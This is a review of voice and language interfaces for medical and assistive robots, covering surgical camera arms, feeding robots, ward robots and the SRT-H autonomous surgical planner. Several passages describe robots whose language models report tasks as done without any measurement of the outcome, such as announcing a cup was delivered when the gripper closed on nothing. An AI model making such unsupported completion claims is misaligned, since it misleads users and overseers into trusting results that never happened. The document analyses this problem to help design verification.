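# Natural language as an interface for robots in medicine and care: benefits, failure modes and assurance

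## How a robot turns speech into movement and reports back

Speech-controlled robots in medicine and care take instructions in ordinary language and often answer aloud. They include arms that feed people with little use of their hands or fetch things for them, mobile robots for hospital wards, and camera holders and instrument arms for operating rooms. Most are still research prototypes. Unlike a chatbot, these robots can turn a misunderstood sentence into a movement near or inside a person's body.

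### From the microphone to the motors

In *VoiceGuard*, Xiao and Cossovich (2026) explain their prototype with the example of a person in a wheelchair who tells a small robotic arm mounted beside the tray to "bring the cup up so I can drink". With a joystick, this person would steer the gripper along one axis at a time, switch modes to rotate the wrist, and switch again to close the gripper.

The microphone records sound, and software must then identify which part of the recording is a command. The wheelchair prototype waits for a wake phrase, "Hey Rudi". Other designs have the user hold down a button, or treat a natural pause as the end of the sentence. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) describes an arm that acts on an utterance only if it ends with the word "execute".

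Speech recognition software converts the recording into text, ideally the eight words of the request. Xiao and Cossovich skip this step and give the raw audio to their language model, which avoids the transcription errors that short commands tend to produce. The prototype still stores a transcript for later audit, but the same model interprets the request and produces the transcript, so both can contain the same mistake.

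A language model, trained on text and here also on sound, interprets an instruction and produces a reply, a plan or a structured command. Its input is the user's words and a written list of what the robot can do. In the cup example, it produces a structured command, which is a machine-readable instruction with fixed fields. The fields specify the cup as the target, a position at the mouth as the destination, the movement program to run and the checks that must pass first. Ordinary software can inspect these fields before the robot moves.

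The next component is the policy, a learned program that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. In the wheelchair prototype, it receives images from a camera on the wrist and another fixed beside the tray, along with a standard task sentence that replaces the user's own wording. It outputs a short sequence of movements, which a controller converts into motor commands. Xiao and Cossovich trained each policy on 50 demonstrations in which a person steered the arm remotely. Each policy covers one object and one destination, so putting the cup back on the tray would need a separate policy.

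In the last step, software generates a reply and a speech synthesiser turns it into sound. The information the software uses to generate the reply varies a great deal between robots, and it determines whether the reply is worth believing.

### Three ways to connect words to movement

The oldest design uses fixed command words. *Scenario-Based Programming of Voice-Controlled Medical Robotic Systems* (Rogowski, 2022) sets out a small grammar for an endoscope, the camera that a surgeon passes into the body. A command consists of "move", a number, a unit and a direction, and the program assigns each word a value, such as −1 for left and 1 for right. Often the surgeon can't give the distance in advance because they want the camera to travel until something comes into view, so the grammar also allows an opening phrase ("move endoscope left"), optional changes ("faster") and a closing "stop". The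 AESOP camera arm, an early voice-controlled robot in the operating room, also relied on a few fixed commands.

A tester can speak every phrase in such a grammar and watch what happens, and no other design can be tested nearly as thoroughly. The drawback is that the surgeon has to use the machine's phrases. People tell a human assistant "a little to the right", which doesn't include a number. Rogowski also encounters a question that didn't arise in manual endoscopy. Because a flexible endoscope moves sideways by bending its tip, it is unclear whether the unit should be millimetres, degrees or fractions of the object on the screen.

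A more flexible design uses a language model to match requests to a list of skills. *ChatGPT-Enabled daVinci Surgical Robot Prototype* (2023) describes a version built at Wayne State University for the da Vinci surgical robot. The surgeon can phrase a request freely, even in Spanish. ChatGPT must answer with a two-letter code, such as TR for "track right", and a program discards any answer that isn't on the permitted list. The system handled 94.2% of 275 sentences correctly, but these came from one scripted paragraph read aloud 25 times, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would handle surgeons' own wording. Most errors ended harmlessly as "not valid", but some requests to track a tool produced the code for keeping a point in view. The program can't catch that mistake because both codes are on the permitted list.

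*VoicePilot* (Padmanabha, Karachiwalla and colleagues, 2024) gave the language model more freedom. The robot is Obi, a commercial feeding arm with a spoon and four bowls, and the model writes short programs from a few functions: scoop from a given bowl, move to the mouth, scrape down the sides. The model can combine these functions, so "three scoops" needs no new one. It can also set speed and scoop depth within limits enforced by other software, but it cannot create a new path for the arm. Eleven older adults without disabilities tried the system, and six had difficulty with requests that went beyond the listed functions, such as mixing two foods or taking exactly two blueberries.

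A longer list of skills helps only if the robot can perform them. In *FEIJOA*, Agarwal, Curtis and colleagues (2026) connected a language model to a four-legged robot with an arm and five skills: navigate, pick, place, push and wipe. The robot completed 35 of 50 tasks in a laboratory with toys, cans and whiteboards. In that setting, physical skills limited the robot more than language did. They caused 13 of the 15 failures, while finding the wrong object or reasoning badly caused the other 2.

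How large each skill should be is still an open question. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gave two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, the same arm and varied only the actions available to them. Across five simulated tasks, both agents succeeded 90% of the time with whole operations such as "pick" and "place", compared with 70% and 60% with small shifts of the gripper. On the real arm, small shifts did better, with success rates of 54% and 66% compared with 36% and 52% for whole operations. Each simulated figure comes from only ten runs, so the exact size of the drop from simulation to the real arm means little. Whole operations probably did worse on the real arm because real grasps slip and real depth cameras make errors, while small steps let the agent look again and correct. Small steps also give a checker less information, because a command such as "two centimetres left" does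 not identify the object being handled.

The most flexible design has no list of predefined skills. It uses a vision-language-action model, which takes images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs movements directly. Nobody has to program a "lift cup to mouth" skill, and the path adapts to the cup's position. But if the user's sentence goes straight into the model, there is no structured command to inspect, only a stream of numbers for the joints. Limits on speed, force and reach still apply, but they would not stop an arm from slowly and gently delivering the wrong cup. As Xiao and Cossovich point out, such protections respond to contact or to an exceeded limit and contain no information about what the user wanted.

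Builders therefore combine the designs. The wheelchair prototype passes a structured command to a vision-language-action model at the end of its chain, so it gives up the open-ended instructions that such models can accept. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes a robot that users steer with muscle signals. Spoken keywords switch that steering on and off, and a separate language model answers questions about the interface aloud.

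### Instructions to the robot, reports from it

A robot can reply to its user in several ways, which need different kinds of evidence. It asks a clarification question before acting if the instruction has more than one reading, as the wheelchair prototype does when the user says only "bring that". In a read-back, it repeats an instruction aloud so that the person who gave it can confirm or correct it. Software can produce both of these replies from the instruction alone. A capability claim, a statement that the robot can do something, needs a record of past trials to support it. A completion claim, a statement that a task is done, is about the physical world, so only a measurement taken after the movement can support it.

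Nothing in the chain requires that measurement. Suppose the gripper closes beside the cup and rises empty. The conversation still contains a request for a drink, the structured command still specifies the cup and the mouth, and the controller still records that the movement finished. A language model can easily generate "here is your cup" from those inputs.

The Obi feeding arm shows that a gap between a robot's report and the actual result can arise even in an ordinary task. Early users could not tell whether the system had registered a command, because the arm took several seconds to move, and some repeated themselves. Padmanabha and colleagues sensibly added audio cues, including ones for the start and completion of an action. But Obi has no built-in perception and follows stored paths, so the completion cue can mean only that the program finished. The arm dug to a set depth however much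 food was left in the bowl, so the amount on the spoon varied, and the cue would be the same whether the spoon was full or empty.

A camera helps verify a robot's claim only if the software that generates the claim receives the images and uses them. In the system that Agarwal and colleagues built, the language model keeps a list of subgoals and assigns each one a status such as done, but it has no access to a true test of success. The team therefore added gripper feedback to show whether the robot is holding something, the robot's position to show whether it has arrived, and pictures from before and after the attempt. A separate model receives only the claim and the pictures and returns success, failure or uncertain. For the cup, the equivalent would be joint sensors to show where the hand went, a gripper sensor to show whether it closed on an object, and a camera to show whether the object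 is the cup and whether it is upright.

Some designers also write the requirement into the language model's instructions. The prompts in *HODAgent* (2026), a system for humanoid robots, forbid unsupported claims of completion and state that issuing a command is not sufficient evidence. Such a rule is easy to add and worth having, but it doesn't give the model any evidence that the task was completed. False completion claims are frequent enough in robot tests that Bai and colleagues score them separately from the physical result. These claims can lead listeners to overtrust a robot, which means relying on it more than its measured reliability justifies.

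### Who moves the instruments in surgery

Most robotic surgery today involves no instructions in words. The surgeon sits at a console and moves hand controls, and the robot reproduces the movements with instruments inside the patient. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* describes the da Vinci as working this way, with the surgeon controlling every movement. The surgeon uses foot pedals, buttons and touchpads for other functions, such as pointing the camera and starting a recording, and the Wayne State prototype was designed to take spoken commands for these.

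In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) searched US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records from 2015 to December 2023 and sorted the 49 surgical robots they found by how much each does on its own.

| Level | Division of work | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon controls the robot continuously | 42 |
| 2, task autonomy | The robot carries out preprogrammed actions for a specific task | 4 |
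| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot draws up a plan for the individual patient and carries it out under the surgeon's supervision | 3 |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot performs whole procedures with minimal human intervention | 0 |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot operates without human involvement | 0 |

Sources disagree about some of the levels in the table. Lee and colleagues assign Level 3 to a robot that mills bone to a plan while the surgeon watches. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, assign Level 4 to autonomous bone milling and to the lasers that reshape the cornea, on the ground that the machine, not a human hand, alters the tissue. The disagreement is more about classification than about what these machines do. They carry out a fixed programme that a person has approved, and nobody directs them by conversation.

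Robots that assist a surgeon autonomously are further from clinical use. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of these robots, about 70% of which concerned guiding the camera. Of the evaluations, 62% used artificial models of the body, and the rest were split evenly between simulation and tissue or organs removed from the body (ex vivo).

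Greater autonomy would change the surgeon's job from operating to supervising. *From the operating room to the cloud* predicts that the surgeon will allocate tasks, watch, and step in when the robot departs from what it should be doing. The surgeon would then rely far more on speech, both to instruct the robot and to hear back from it. A surgeon at a console knows what the instrument is doing partly because they are moving it. But a surgeon who tells a robot to close a wound starts a long series of movements with one sentence, and can follow its progress only through the screen and the robot's reports.

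### The operating room, the ward and the home

In the operating room, the speaker is a trained professional and other staff are within reach. In *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, surgeons keep authority over planning, decisions during the operation and emergency takeover. The difficulty is time, because an instrument already touching tissue can do damage in less than the one to two seconds that the Wayne State prototype needed to process a sentence. Rogowski therefore asks for short commands that take effect without significant delay.

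Many different people may speak to a robot on a ward. *Human–Robot Interaction in Indoor Mobile Robotics* (Khan and Thurow, 2026) surveys robots used by people ranging from healthcare professionals to elderly residents, for tasks that include carrying supplies and distributing medication. A collision in a corridor hurts someone at once, while medicine delivered to the wrong bed may not cause harm until hours later, giving a nurse some chance to notice the mistake first.

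At home, the person speaking to the robot may also be the person its arm could injure. Xiao and Cossovich note that an assistive arm moves towards the user's body while the user often cannot physically intervene, and that the microphone picks up a caregiver's speech as easily as the user's. If the caregiver has left the room, a user who cannot push the arm away or reach a switch can only use a stop command, a spoken word meant to halt the robot at once.

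## Where voice commands help: operating rooms and assistive arms

In the 1990s, surgeons were steering a robotic arm called AESOP (Automated Endoscopic System for Optimal Positioning) by voice. The arm held the laparoscope, the rigid camera tube used in keyhole surgery. A surgeon doing keyhole surgery has an instrument in each hand, so an assistant normally holds and aims the camera. AESOP let the surgeon control the view directly with a hand control, a foot pedal or spoken commands. Because it accepted all three, researchers could test whether voice control was faster or more precise than the alternatives.

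### Three verdicts on one camera arm

Allaf, Jackman and colleagues (1998), in *Laparoscopic visual field*, compared pedal and voice control of a laparoscopic camera. Five surgeons steered the camera around four targets at different heights in a training box, stopping with a cross hair on each. They did this five times with the pedal and then five times by voice. The paper calls the set-up ex vivo, but the surgeons aimed at targets rather than removed tissue.

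A run took 43 seconds on average with the foot pedal and 97 seconds by voice. The surgeons overshot a target 3.2 times per run with the pedal and 1.4 times by voice. The pedal drew a surgeon's attention away from the picture 1.4 times per run, when the surgeon looked down to find it. Voice control did so 4.8 times per run, when the software missed a command or got it wrong.

Voice was more precise but took more than twice as long. The precision may have little to do with speech. AESOP accepted two kinds of spoken command. One moved the camera until the surgeon said stop, and the other moved it by a small fixed amount. Allaf and colleagues suggest that the fixed steps partly explain the result, because a surgeon who approaches a target in small steps rarely overshoots it but takes a long time to reach it. They expected that practice with the continuous commands would make surgeons faster and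 possibly less accurate. A pedal with a fixed-step setting might have been just as accurate, but the study didn't include one.

The design also favored the pedal in some ways and voice in another. All five surgeons had used the pedal before, three of them about twice a week, and they were still getting faster by voice in the fifth run. The course also kept the camera moving almost constantly, so the surgeons could keep a foot on the pedal. In a real operation the surgeon moves the camera, works for a while and then has to find the pedal again. But the surgeons always did the voice runs second, when they knew the course better. Two of the seven authors were unpaid consultants to Computer Motion, which made the robot.

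In the same year, Mettler, Ibrahim and Jonat described a year of using AESOP in gynaecological surgery. Across 50 patients, they found voice control faster than foot or hand control, the opposite of the training-box result. One plausible reason is that the pauses between camera movements slow a surgeon using the pedal but not one using voice.

Kraft, Jäger and colleagues (2004), in *The AESOP robot system in laparoscopic surgery*, reported the least favourable results. Their randomised study compared the voice-controlled arm with a human assistant in 120 patients with gallstones and 120 with a groin hernia. Preparation and surgery both took significantly longer with the robot. Surgeons gave it more commands than they gave an assistant, corrected the camera by hand more often, and thought the operations went less smoothly. They could use AESOP in 94% of cases, and needed one person fewer when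 they did.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team compared. Allaf and Mettler both compared ways of steering the same robot, while Kraft compared a robot with a human assistant. A good assistant also responds to spoken commands, but understands "a bit more" by following the operation and often moves the camera before the surgeon asks, which probably explains the extra commands with the robot. The longer preparation comes from setting up the robot and would remain if the surgeon steered it by pedal. Kraft's trial is therefore the best evidence on whether a hospital should have bought AESOP, but weak evidence on whether speech is a good way to steer a camera.

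Later studies have not established whether voice control is better than foot or hand control. Basha, Anbatawi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human-Robot Interfaces for Maneuvering Surgical Laparoscopes using Robotic Scope Assistant Systems*, list six earlier comparisons. Two favoured the foot, one favoured voice over the hand, and three were inconclusive. Where surgeons preferred the foot, it was because the voice systems misrecognised words and the camera lagged before moving. AESOP is no longer sold, and neither are three of the other eight camera robots in their list. *First experience with THE AUTOLAP™ SYSTEM (2018)* attributes the poor sales of camera robots steered by voice, joystick, eye or head movements to their disrupting the surgeon's work. The team was testing a rival robot that steers by analysing the image, so it had some interest in that explanation, but the explanation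 fits what Kraft's surgeons reported.

### Lights, gas and cameras

Voice control worked much better for the other equipment in the room. HERMES, also from Computer Motion, let surgeons adjust several devices by voice instead of asking the circulating nurse, who works outside the sterile area and can touch the controls.

*Utility of a voice-activated system in minimally invasive surgery (2005)* covers 30 keyhole operations by one surgeon, who gave the system, HERMES, 586 commands, about 20 per operation. It interpreted every one correctly. The most common were for the gas that inflates the abdomen (170), the light source (135) and camera adjustment (128). An observer recorded that the nurse was free for 22.7% of the commands, busy with another task for 60% and out of the room for 17.3%, so without HERMES the surgeon would have had to interrupt or wait for her for 77% of the requests.

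This is a good but indirect argument for voice control. The study had no comparison group, so it did not measure time saved. The nurse may also have left the room more often because she knew HERMES was handling the equipment.

Products also differ in how reliably they recognise commands. In *Integrated operation systems and voice recognition in minimally invasive surgery* (Perrakis, Hohenberger and Horbach, 2012), 74 people from five countries used two commercial voice systems to control an operating table, gas pressure, a video recorder and a light. Surgeons had to repeat an average of 2.4 commands with the Siemens system and 14.7 with the Karl Storz system. The tasks were the same, so the sixfold difference comes from the products. Results from one recogniser, whether as good as HERMES's or as poor as AESOP's, therefore may not hold for voice control in general.

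### Requests with an end, and movements without one

A request for more gas pressure is discrete because the surgeon can fully specify the result in advance, and anyone can tell when the equipment has reached it. Steering a camera onto a bleeding vessel is continuous. The surgeon finds the end point by watching the picture and stopping at the right moment, as with the open-ended commands in Rogowski's grammar.

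Delay makes speech a poor tool for the second kind of job. If a camera moves at speed *v* and stops *t* seconds after the surgeon decides to stop it, it overshoots by *v* × *t*. To keep the overshoot below *e*, the speed must stay below *e*/*t*, so covering a distance *d* takes at least *d* × *t*/*e* seconds.

Suppose, with invented but reasonable numbers, that the camera must move 50 millimetres and stop within 2 millimetres of its target. With a hand control that has a 0.2-second delay, the camera can move at up to 10 millimetres per second and arrive in 5 seconds. If a spoken "stop" takes one second to say and recognise, the camera can move at only 2 millimetres per second, and the same move takes 25 seconds. A surgeon can compensate by speaking early, but only if the delay is consistent, which it usually isn't with speech recognition. Moving the camera in fixed steps removes most of the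 overshoot, but the surgeon then has to give a separate command for every few millimetres.

Some designers have therefore combined voice with another control. Basha and colleagues tested a system in which a spoken command such as "move left" only selected the camera's direction, and a foot switch started and stopped the movement. They compared this setup with head movements, eye movements, a keypad and a small joystick on path-following and targeting tasks in simulators. Even with the foot switch, voice control suffered from delay. The hand controls did best on every measure.

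These results roughly support the rule that surgeons should control the lights by voice and the camera by hand. But the camera needed voice control because the surgeon's hands are full, and the rule doesn't account for that.

### A faster camera on the da Vinci

On the da Vinci robot, the surgeon uses the same two hand controls for the instruments and the camera. To change the view, the surgeon holds down a pedal to freeze the instruments, moves the camera, and then releases the pedal. In *Speech-mediated manipulation of da Vinci surgical system for continuous surgical flow*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2024) replaced this routine with seven voice commands: "Endo" followed by up, down, left, right, in, out or stop. The camera kept moving until the user said "Endo stop".

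Controlling the camera by voice was much faster in a test with 20 surgeons and 18 people without medical training. They used a research version of the robot with a camera arm that the team had built, and half of them started with each method. In one task, they followed a square with 10-centimetre sides, moving the camera and gripping with an instrument at each corner. Voice control cut the surgeons' average time from 133 to 70 seconds. In another, they gripped coloured spikes on two separate targets, moving the view between them, and the surgeons' time fell from 79 to 59 seconds. The novices improved by similar amounts. Both groups were faster with voice control even though the software missed or misread 138 of 1,157 commands.

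The usual method was probably slower because participants had to press the pedal, move the camera and reposition the hand controls, whereas with speech they could keep using the instruments while the camera moved. The tasks also required little precision, since participants only had to get a target into view, and Kim and colleagues timed them without measuring overshoot. So the experiment shows that speech can be faster than a hand control for rough camera movements when the hands would otherwise have to stop working. It does not show whether speech can position a camera accurately.

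The surgeons were faster with speech but rated the two methods almost equally usable, at 57.0 and 57.1 out of 100. They reported less physical demand and effort with speech, but their average frustration rose from 33 to 47 on a 100-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance. Repeating commands that the camera did not respond to is annoying even when the task takes less time, and that might matter over a long operation.

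### Talking to the screen and the room

Surgeons also want to consult information during an operation, where a mistake usually wastes only a few seconds. *Voice-Interactive Surgical Agent for Multimodal Patient Data Control* (Park, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents VISA, a system for surgeons working at a da Vinci console. VISA places patient records, CT scans and a three-dimensional model of the lungs over the surgical video, so the surgeon does not have to turn to another monitor. It does not move the robot.

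VISA transcribes each command with speech recognition. A language model then corrects the transcript and picks one of three programs (records, scans or the lung model), and that program determines the action and its settings. The team tested VISA with 240 commands and the data of one patient who had undergone lung surgery. Every step was correct at the first attempt for 65.8% of the commands. The result on the screen was correct more often (89.2%) because later steps repaired mistakes in the transcript. When the speaker could repeat a command that VISA had rejected, this figure rose to 95.8%.

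About one request in 24 therefore gave the wrong result. This is tolerable when displaying a scan on a screen, since the surgeon can see the mistake and ask again. VISA's delays would be harder to accept for controlling a camera. It took about two seconds to recognise its wake word, "davinci", and kept recording until it detected four seconds of silence. It also missed the wake word in 34 of 300 attempts.

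Some of the commands did involve positioning, and they show that speech does this well when positions have numbers. The slices of a CT scan are numbered, so a surgeon can say "coronal plus 100" to move exactly 100 slices, but tissue has no such numbers. People who don't know the number repeat the direction instead. With a default step of 10, VISA turned "move left left left" into a shift of 40 rather than 30. Park and colleagues count this as a correct reading of an informal request, and it is close enough on a scan, but an instrument that moved a third further than the surgeon meant could cut something.

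Requests that combined two actions were also harder. Three of the 15 in the test failed, including "Can you zoom in and rotate to the left?" Each half of that sentence is a discrete request. Speech can express such requests well, but a language model can still mishandle them.

*A Voice-Interactive Multi-Agent System for Smart Operating Rooms* (Zhou, 2026) describes a system that takes voice commands, as HERMES did, but interprets them with a language model. It is meant to control surgical lights, operating tables, endoscope displays and electrosurgical units, which cut tissue with electric current. HERMES needed set commands, but here a nurse or surgeon can say "make the light brighter and then switch to the endoscope view". The language model turns this into two structured commands, and the software runs them at the same time.

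To save time, the software starts the devices while the language model is still generating its spoken reply. Any claim in the reply that an action is complete is therefore not based on a measurement, because no device has reported back yet. Zhou, who works for a surgical equipment company, estimates the time saved but labels the estimates as theoretical. The paper contains no accuracy measurements, and there have been no large trials in operating rooms yet. For now, HERMES has better clinical evidence than its successor, at least on the narrow question of whether it did what the surgeon asked.

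Zhou also describes a robotic scrub nurse, a laboratory prototype in which a robotic arm delivers an instrument in response to a spoken request. In principle, the task is very well suited to speech, because surgeons already ask human scrub nurses for instruments by name, and the name completely specifies what they want. The handover is difficult because the arm has to find a moving hand and present the right end of a sharp object to it, and the words don't help with that. Zhou gives no success rate for the prototype, and the description calls for some caution because the same comparison misdescribes another system. Zhou says VISA controls the da Vinci through GPT-4, but VISA controls images and runs on Gemma 3.

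### Naming a movement and leaving the steering to a policy

In *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (October 2026), Rodriguez, Mazza and colleagues described a policy that steers a stereo endoscope automatically, using the endoscope's images and a spoken request converted to text. They trained it on 235 demonstrations, about 40 minutes of recording, in which a person steered the robot arm with a joystick. They then tested six requests, ten times each, on a phantom, an artificial model of the abdomen.

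| Request | What the camera should do | Successes out of 10 | Average time, policy | Average time, person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Move in on the tissue between two instruments | 10 | 9.4 s | 7.4 s |
| Overview | Move back for a wider view | 10 | 7.4 s | 6.9 s |
| Stop | Hold still | 10 | – | – |
| Search tip | Find an instrument and centre the view near its tip | 8 | 15.3 s | 8.0 s |
| Follow tip | Track an instrument along a structure | 8 | 34.7 s | 13.1 s |
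| Level horizon | Turn the picture upright | 5 | 36.0 s | 9.7 s |

In this arrangement, the surgeon gives only discrete inputs. One phrase selects a behaviour, and if the camera needs a target, the surgeon points to it with an instrument. This may be the best solution so far to AESOP's problem, because the surgeon uses speech only to choose the movement and doesn't have to steer by saying "left a bit" or judge when to say "stop".

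The continuous part is still difficult, but the policy now has to handle it. The policy receives only the current image and keeps no record of how the camera has just moved, so it can lose track of a search or correct the same error repeatedly. It also has no reliable cue for which way is up inside the abdomen, which probably explains the poor result for levelling the horizon. Even when the policy succeeded, it took more than three times as long as a person, and the averages exclude failed attempts.

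Each request was tested only ten times, and a policy that succeeds three times out of four would still get ten out of ten in about one test in 18. The demonstrations also used one instruction for each behaviour, so the experiment can't show how the policy would respond to surgeons' own wording. The results, which Rodriguez and colleagues call preliminary, are best read as evidence that the division of labour can work.

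Verbal commands could also direct surgical instruments, not just the camera. SRT-H, an experimental surgical robot, accepts instructions in words while a policy moves the instruments. The risk is greater than with a camera, because a poorly executed request can damage tissue rather than just give a poor view.

### What happened to the patients

Almost none of these studies measured whether patients had better outcomes. Allaf, Kim, Basha and Rodriguez worked with training boxes, test benches, simulators and a phantom. Perrakis tested equipment controls, and VISA used recordings from a patient whose operation was already over.

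The studies in real operations mostly recorded how the work went. Kraft and colleagues measured time, the course of the operation and the surgeon's comfort, while the HERMES study recorded commands and where the nurse was. These measures are not health outcomes, though they matter to patients indirectly, since a shorter operation means less time under anaesthesia.

*Preliminary results of using a voice-controlled robotic camera driver* covers 30 patients who had their prostate removed by keyhole surgery, with either a voice-controlled camera holder or the surgeon holding the camera. The researchers collected data on both the cancer and the surgery, and the advantage they describe is a steadier picture. With so few patients, the study could detect only a very large difference in how well the operation controlled the cancer between the two groups.

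Basha and colleagues also cite comparisons of camera robots with human assistants that found no significant difference in surgical outcomes. This is mildly reassuring about the robots, but it is little evidence for or against voice control, because surgeons steer such robots in several ways. The arguments for voice control in surgery are therefore convenience, speed in some tasks and smaller teams.

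### People who cannot use a joystick

A surgeon who dislikes voice control can use a pedal, but someone with little use of their hands may have to call a carer instead. This changes what counts as good performance. A voice command that takes twice as long as a pedal is a serious drawback in an operating room, but the same delay may matter little at a dinner table if it lets someone take a drink without asking anyone.

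Even people who can use a joystick have good reason to want another way to control an assistive arm. An ordinary joystick moves along two axes, but placing a gripper at any position and angle and closing it takes seven independent movements, so the user must keep switching among at least four modes. A user who forgets the current mode may tilt a cup instead of raising it.

Switching modes is a discrete request, while pushing the stick is continuous steering. The surgical evidence therefore suggests a modest use of speech that needs no language model. The user would say "rotate" or "grip" to switch modes and keep using the stick for the movement itself. The muscle-controlled home robot already uses a similar division. This only helps people who have some controllable movement left. Someone without any needs a robot that can complete the whole movement from a request.

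The feeding arm Obi follows stored paths, so a user can make a discrete request, such as "a scoop from the second bowl", and never has to steer. The request for exactly two blueberries also had a clear end point, but the arm had no way to carry it out. Later in 2024, Yuan and colleagues presented a speech interface for the same arm. Their work draws on the same group of older adults as Padmanabha's study, so it isn't independent support.

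A stored path can miss because the user's mouth is not always in the same place. If the spoon stops three centimetres to the left, the user has to steer it by voice again while it is close to their face. The wheelchair arm's camera-based policy should cope better with a cup or tray that has shifted. Meals also raise a problem that surgeons don't face, because a person with a spoon in their mouth can't speak clearly and may need the robot to back away at that moment.

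The Obi participants had no disabilities, so their experience is useful for finding confusing features. But it can't show whether people who depend on such an arm would eat more, choke less or need less help, which are the outcomes that would justify giving them one.

Many of the people who would gain most from voice control also have trouble speaking. Motor neurone disease, cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease and stroke can weaken the hands and cause dysarthria, which is slurred, slow or faint speech resulting from difficulty controlling the speech muscles. Speech recognisers trained mainly on typical voices make more mistakes with dysarthric speech.

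In the surgical tests, even healthy speakers were sometimes misunderstood. Kim's team attributes the missed commands partly to the participants being Koreans speaking English words, although they had only seven phrases to say. VISA reached its best score partly because people who were misunderstood repeated the command more clearly. A person with dysarthria may not be able to do that, and repeating a sentence several times is tiring.

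An older kind of recogniser, which matches commands against recordings of the user's own voice, might suit these users better than a newer one. AESOP worked this way, and each surgeon recorded 23 words six times before using it. Such a recogniser can work for someone whose speech is atypical, as long as they say each word in much the same way every time and make it distinct from the others. It would not allow free conversation, and it could fail in the evening if tiredness changes the person's voice, so it would need testing at different times of day with people who have dysarthria. With any recogniser, these users also need a way to stop the arm that does not depend on their voice.

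## Supervising and correcting an autonomous surgical robot in words

An autonomous surgical robot chooses its own movements, unlike a camera that a surgeon steers by voice. The surgeon therefore has to find out what the robot is about to do and, if that is wrong, change it in time. Some researchers hope language can help with both tasks. If the robot plans in ordinary sentences, a surgeon could read the plan and correct it in words.

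The best-known attempt is SRT-H, the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, which Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) used to carry out one stage of gallbladder removal on pig organs outside the body.

### A planner that writes sentences

SRT-H runs on a da Vinci robot and has two learned parts. A planner, called the high-level policy, generates a written instruction from the endoscope image. A movement policy, called the low-level policy, moves the arms using that instruction and images from the endoscope and small cameras on the instruments.

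The planner updates its output every three seconds, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the work from DeepLearning.AI. It looks at the five latest endoscope frames and produces three things:

- a task instruction, such as "place second clip on left tube"
- a corrective instruction, such as "move the right gripper away from me"
- a correction flag, which is either true or false

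The movement policy receives the task instruction if the flag is false and the corrective instruction if it is true. It then generates about two seconds of movement. Suppose the clip applier slides past the tube. The task is still to place the second clip, but the flag turns true and the policy receives an instruction to bring the gripper back. Once the gripper is in position, the flag turns false and clipping resumes.

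The planner learned from two sets of recordings when to raise the flag. In the regular set, a person steered the robot through each task normally. In the recovery set, the person deliberately put the robot in a bad position, for example by missing a grasp or misaligning the grippers, and then showed how to recover. *SRT-H* reports that the flag was false throughout the regular set and true throughout the recovery set.

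A person can also replace the planner's correction with a spoken one. The Robot Report gives "move the left arm a bit to the left" as an example, and adds that the robot learns from such feedback. Similarly, in an earlier system, *Yell At Your Robot*, spoken corrections temporarily overrode the planner, and the team later used them to retrain it. Some evidence suggests that this kind of teaching works on ordinary robots. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* reports an average 20.0% improvement in success rate across simulated and physical tasks.

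### Eight gallbladders

Before removing a gallbladder, a surgeon must close and cut two tubes: the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery, which carries blood. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides this stage into 17 tasks. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder, then places three clips on the left tube, returning to its starting position after each one for a new clip. It cuts the tube and returns again. Then it repeats those eight tasks on the right tube.

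Kim, Chen and colleagues trained SRT-H on about 18,000 demonstrations from more than 30 pig gallbladders, roughly 20 hours of recording. On eight gallbladders not used in training, it completed all 17 tasks without human intervention, except that it paused for people to load clips and swap tools. In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, it moved the instruments more smoothly and over a shorter distance but took nearly 41% longer.

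Eight organs is a small sample, and the organs used in this work are prepared in advance. For the training recordings, people had already dissected the tissue to expose the two tubes, and a third robot arm held the gallbladder up. The team excluded about 10% of the organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. There was also no breathing motion or bleeding, although SRT-H coped with red dye that simulated blood, which was not in its training data.

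The eight runs are good evidence that a robot can use sentences to correct itself. However, nobody corrected the robot during these runs, so they do not show how well a surgeon can correct it by speaking, which is the more important limit for oversight.

The team also ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see what each contributes. They tested SRT-H without corrective instructions, without the instrument cameras, without the fine-tuning on language corrections, and as a single policy with no separate planner. They compared success, duration and recovery from bad positions, and concluded that the two-part design improves recovery.

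That is a reason to have a planner that sends corrections, but the corrections might not need to be in words. The planner picks each one from 18 classes of motion, so a code from 1 to 18 would probably steer the movement policy about as well. The main advantage of a sentence over a code is that a person can understand it, so the surgeon's use of these sentences most needs testing.

### Why recovery matters over 17 tasks

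Small error rates on individual tasks compound over a long procedure. If each task succeeds with probability *p*, tasks fail independently and one failure ends the run, then the chance of completing all 17 tasks is *p*¹⁷. A robot that succeeds at 95% of tasks would finish only 42% of its operations. At 99% per task, it would finish 84%. To finish 95% of operations, it would need a success rate of about 99.7% per task (0.95^(1/17)).

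Very few learned policies succeed 99.7% of the time at the first attempt, so the ability to recover from failures is valuable. If the first attempt succeeds with probability *a* and the robot repairs a share *r* of its failures, each task succeeds with probability *a* + (1 − *a*)*r*. A robot that starts at 95% reaches 99.7% if it repairs about 94% of its failures.

The same calculation shows how much a supervising surgeon would have to contribute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot gets 95% of tasks right at first and corrects four fifths of the rest itself. One task in 100 still fails, and the surgeon would have to rescue 70% of those for 95% of operations to be completed. With 17 tasks per operation, such a failure would occur in only about one operation in six. The surgeon would spend most of the time watching a robot that needs no help, and would then have to notice a failure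 within seconds.

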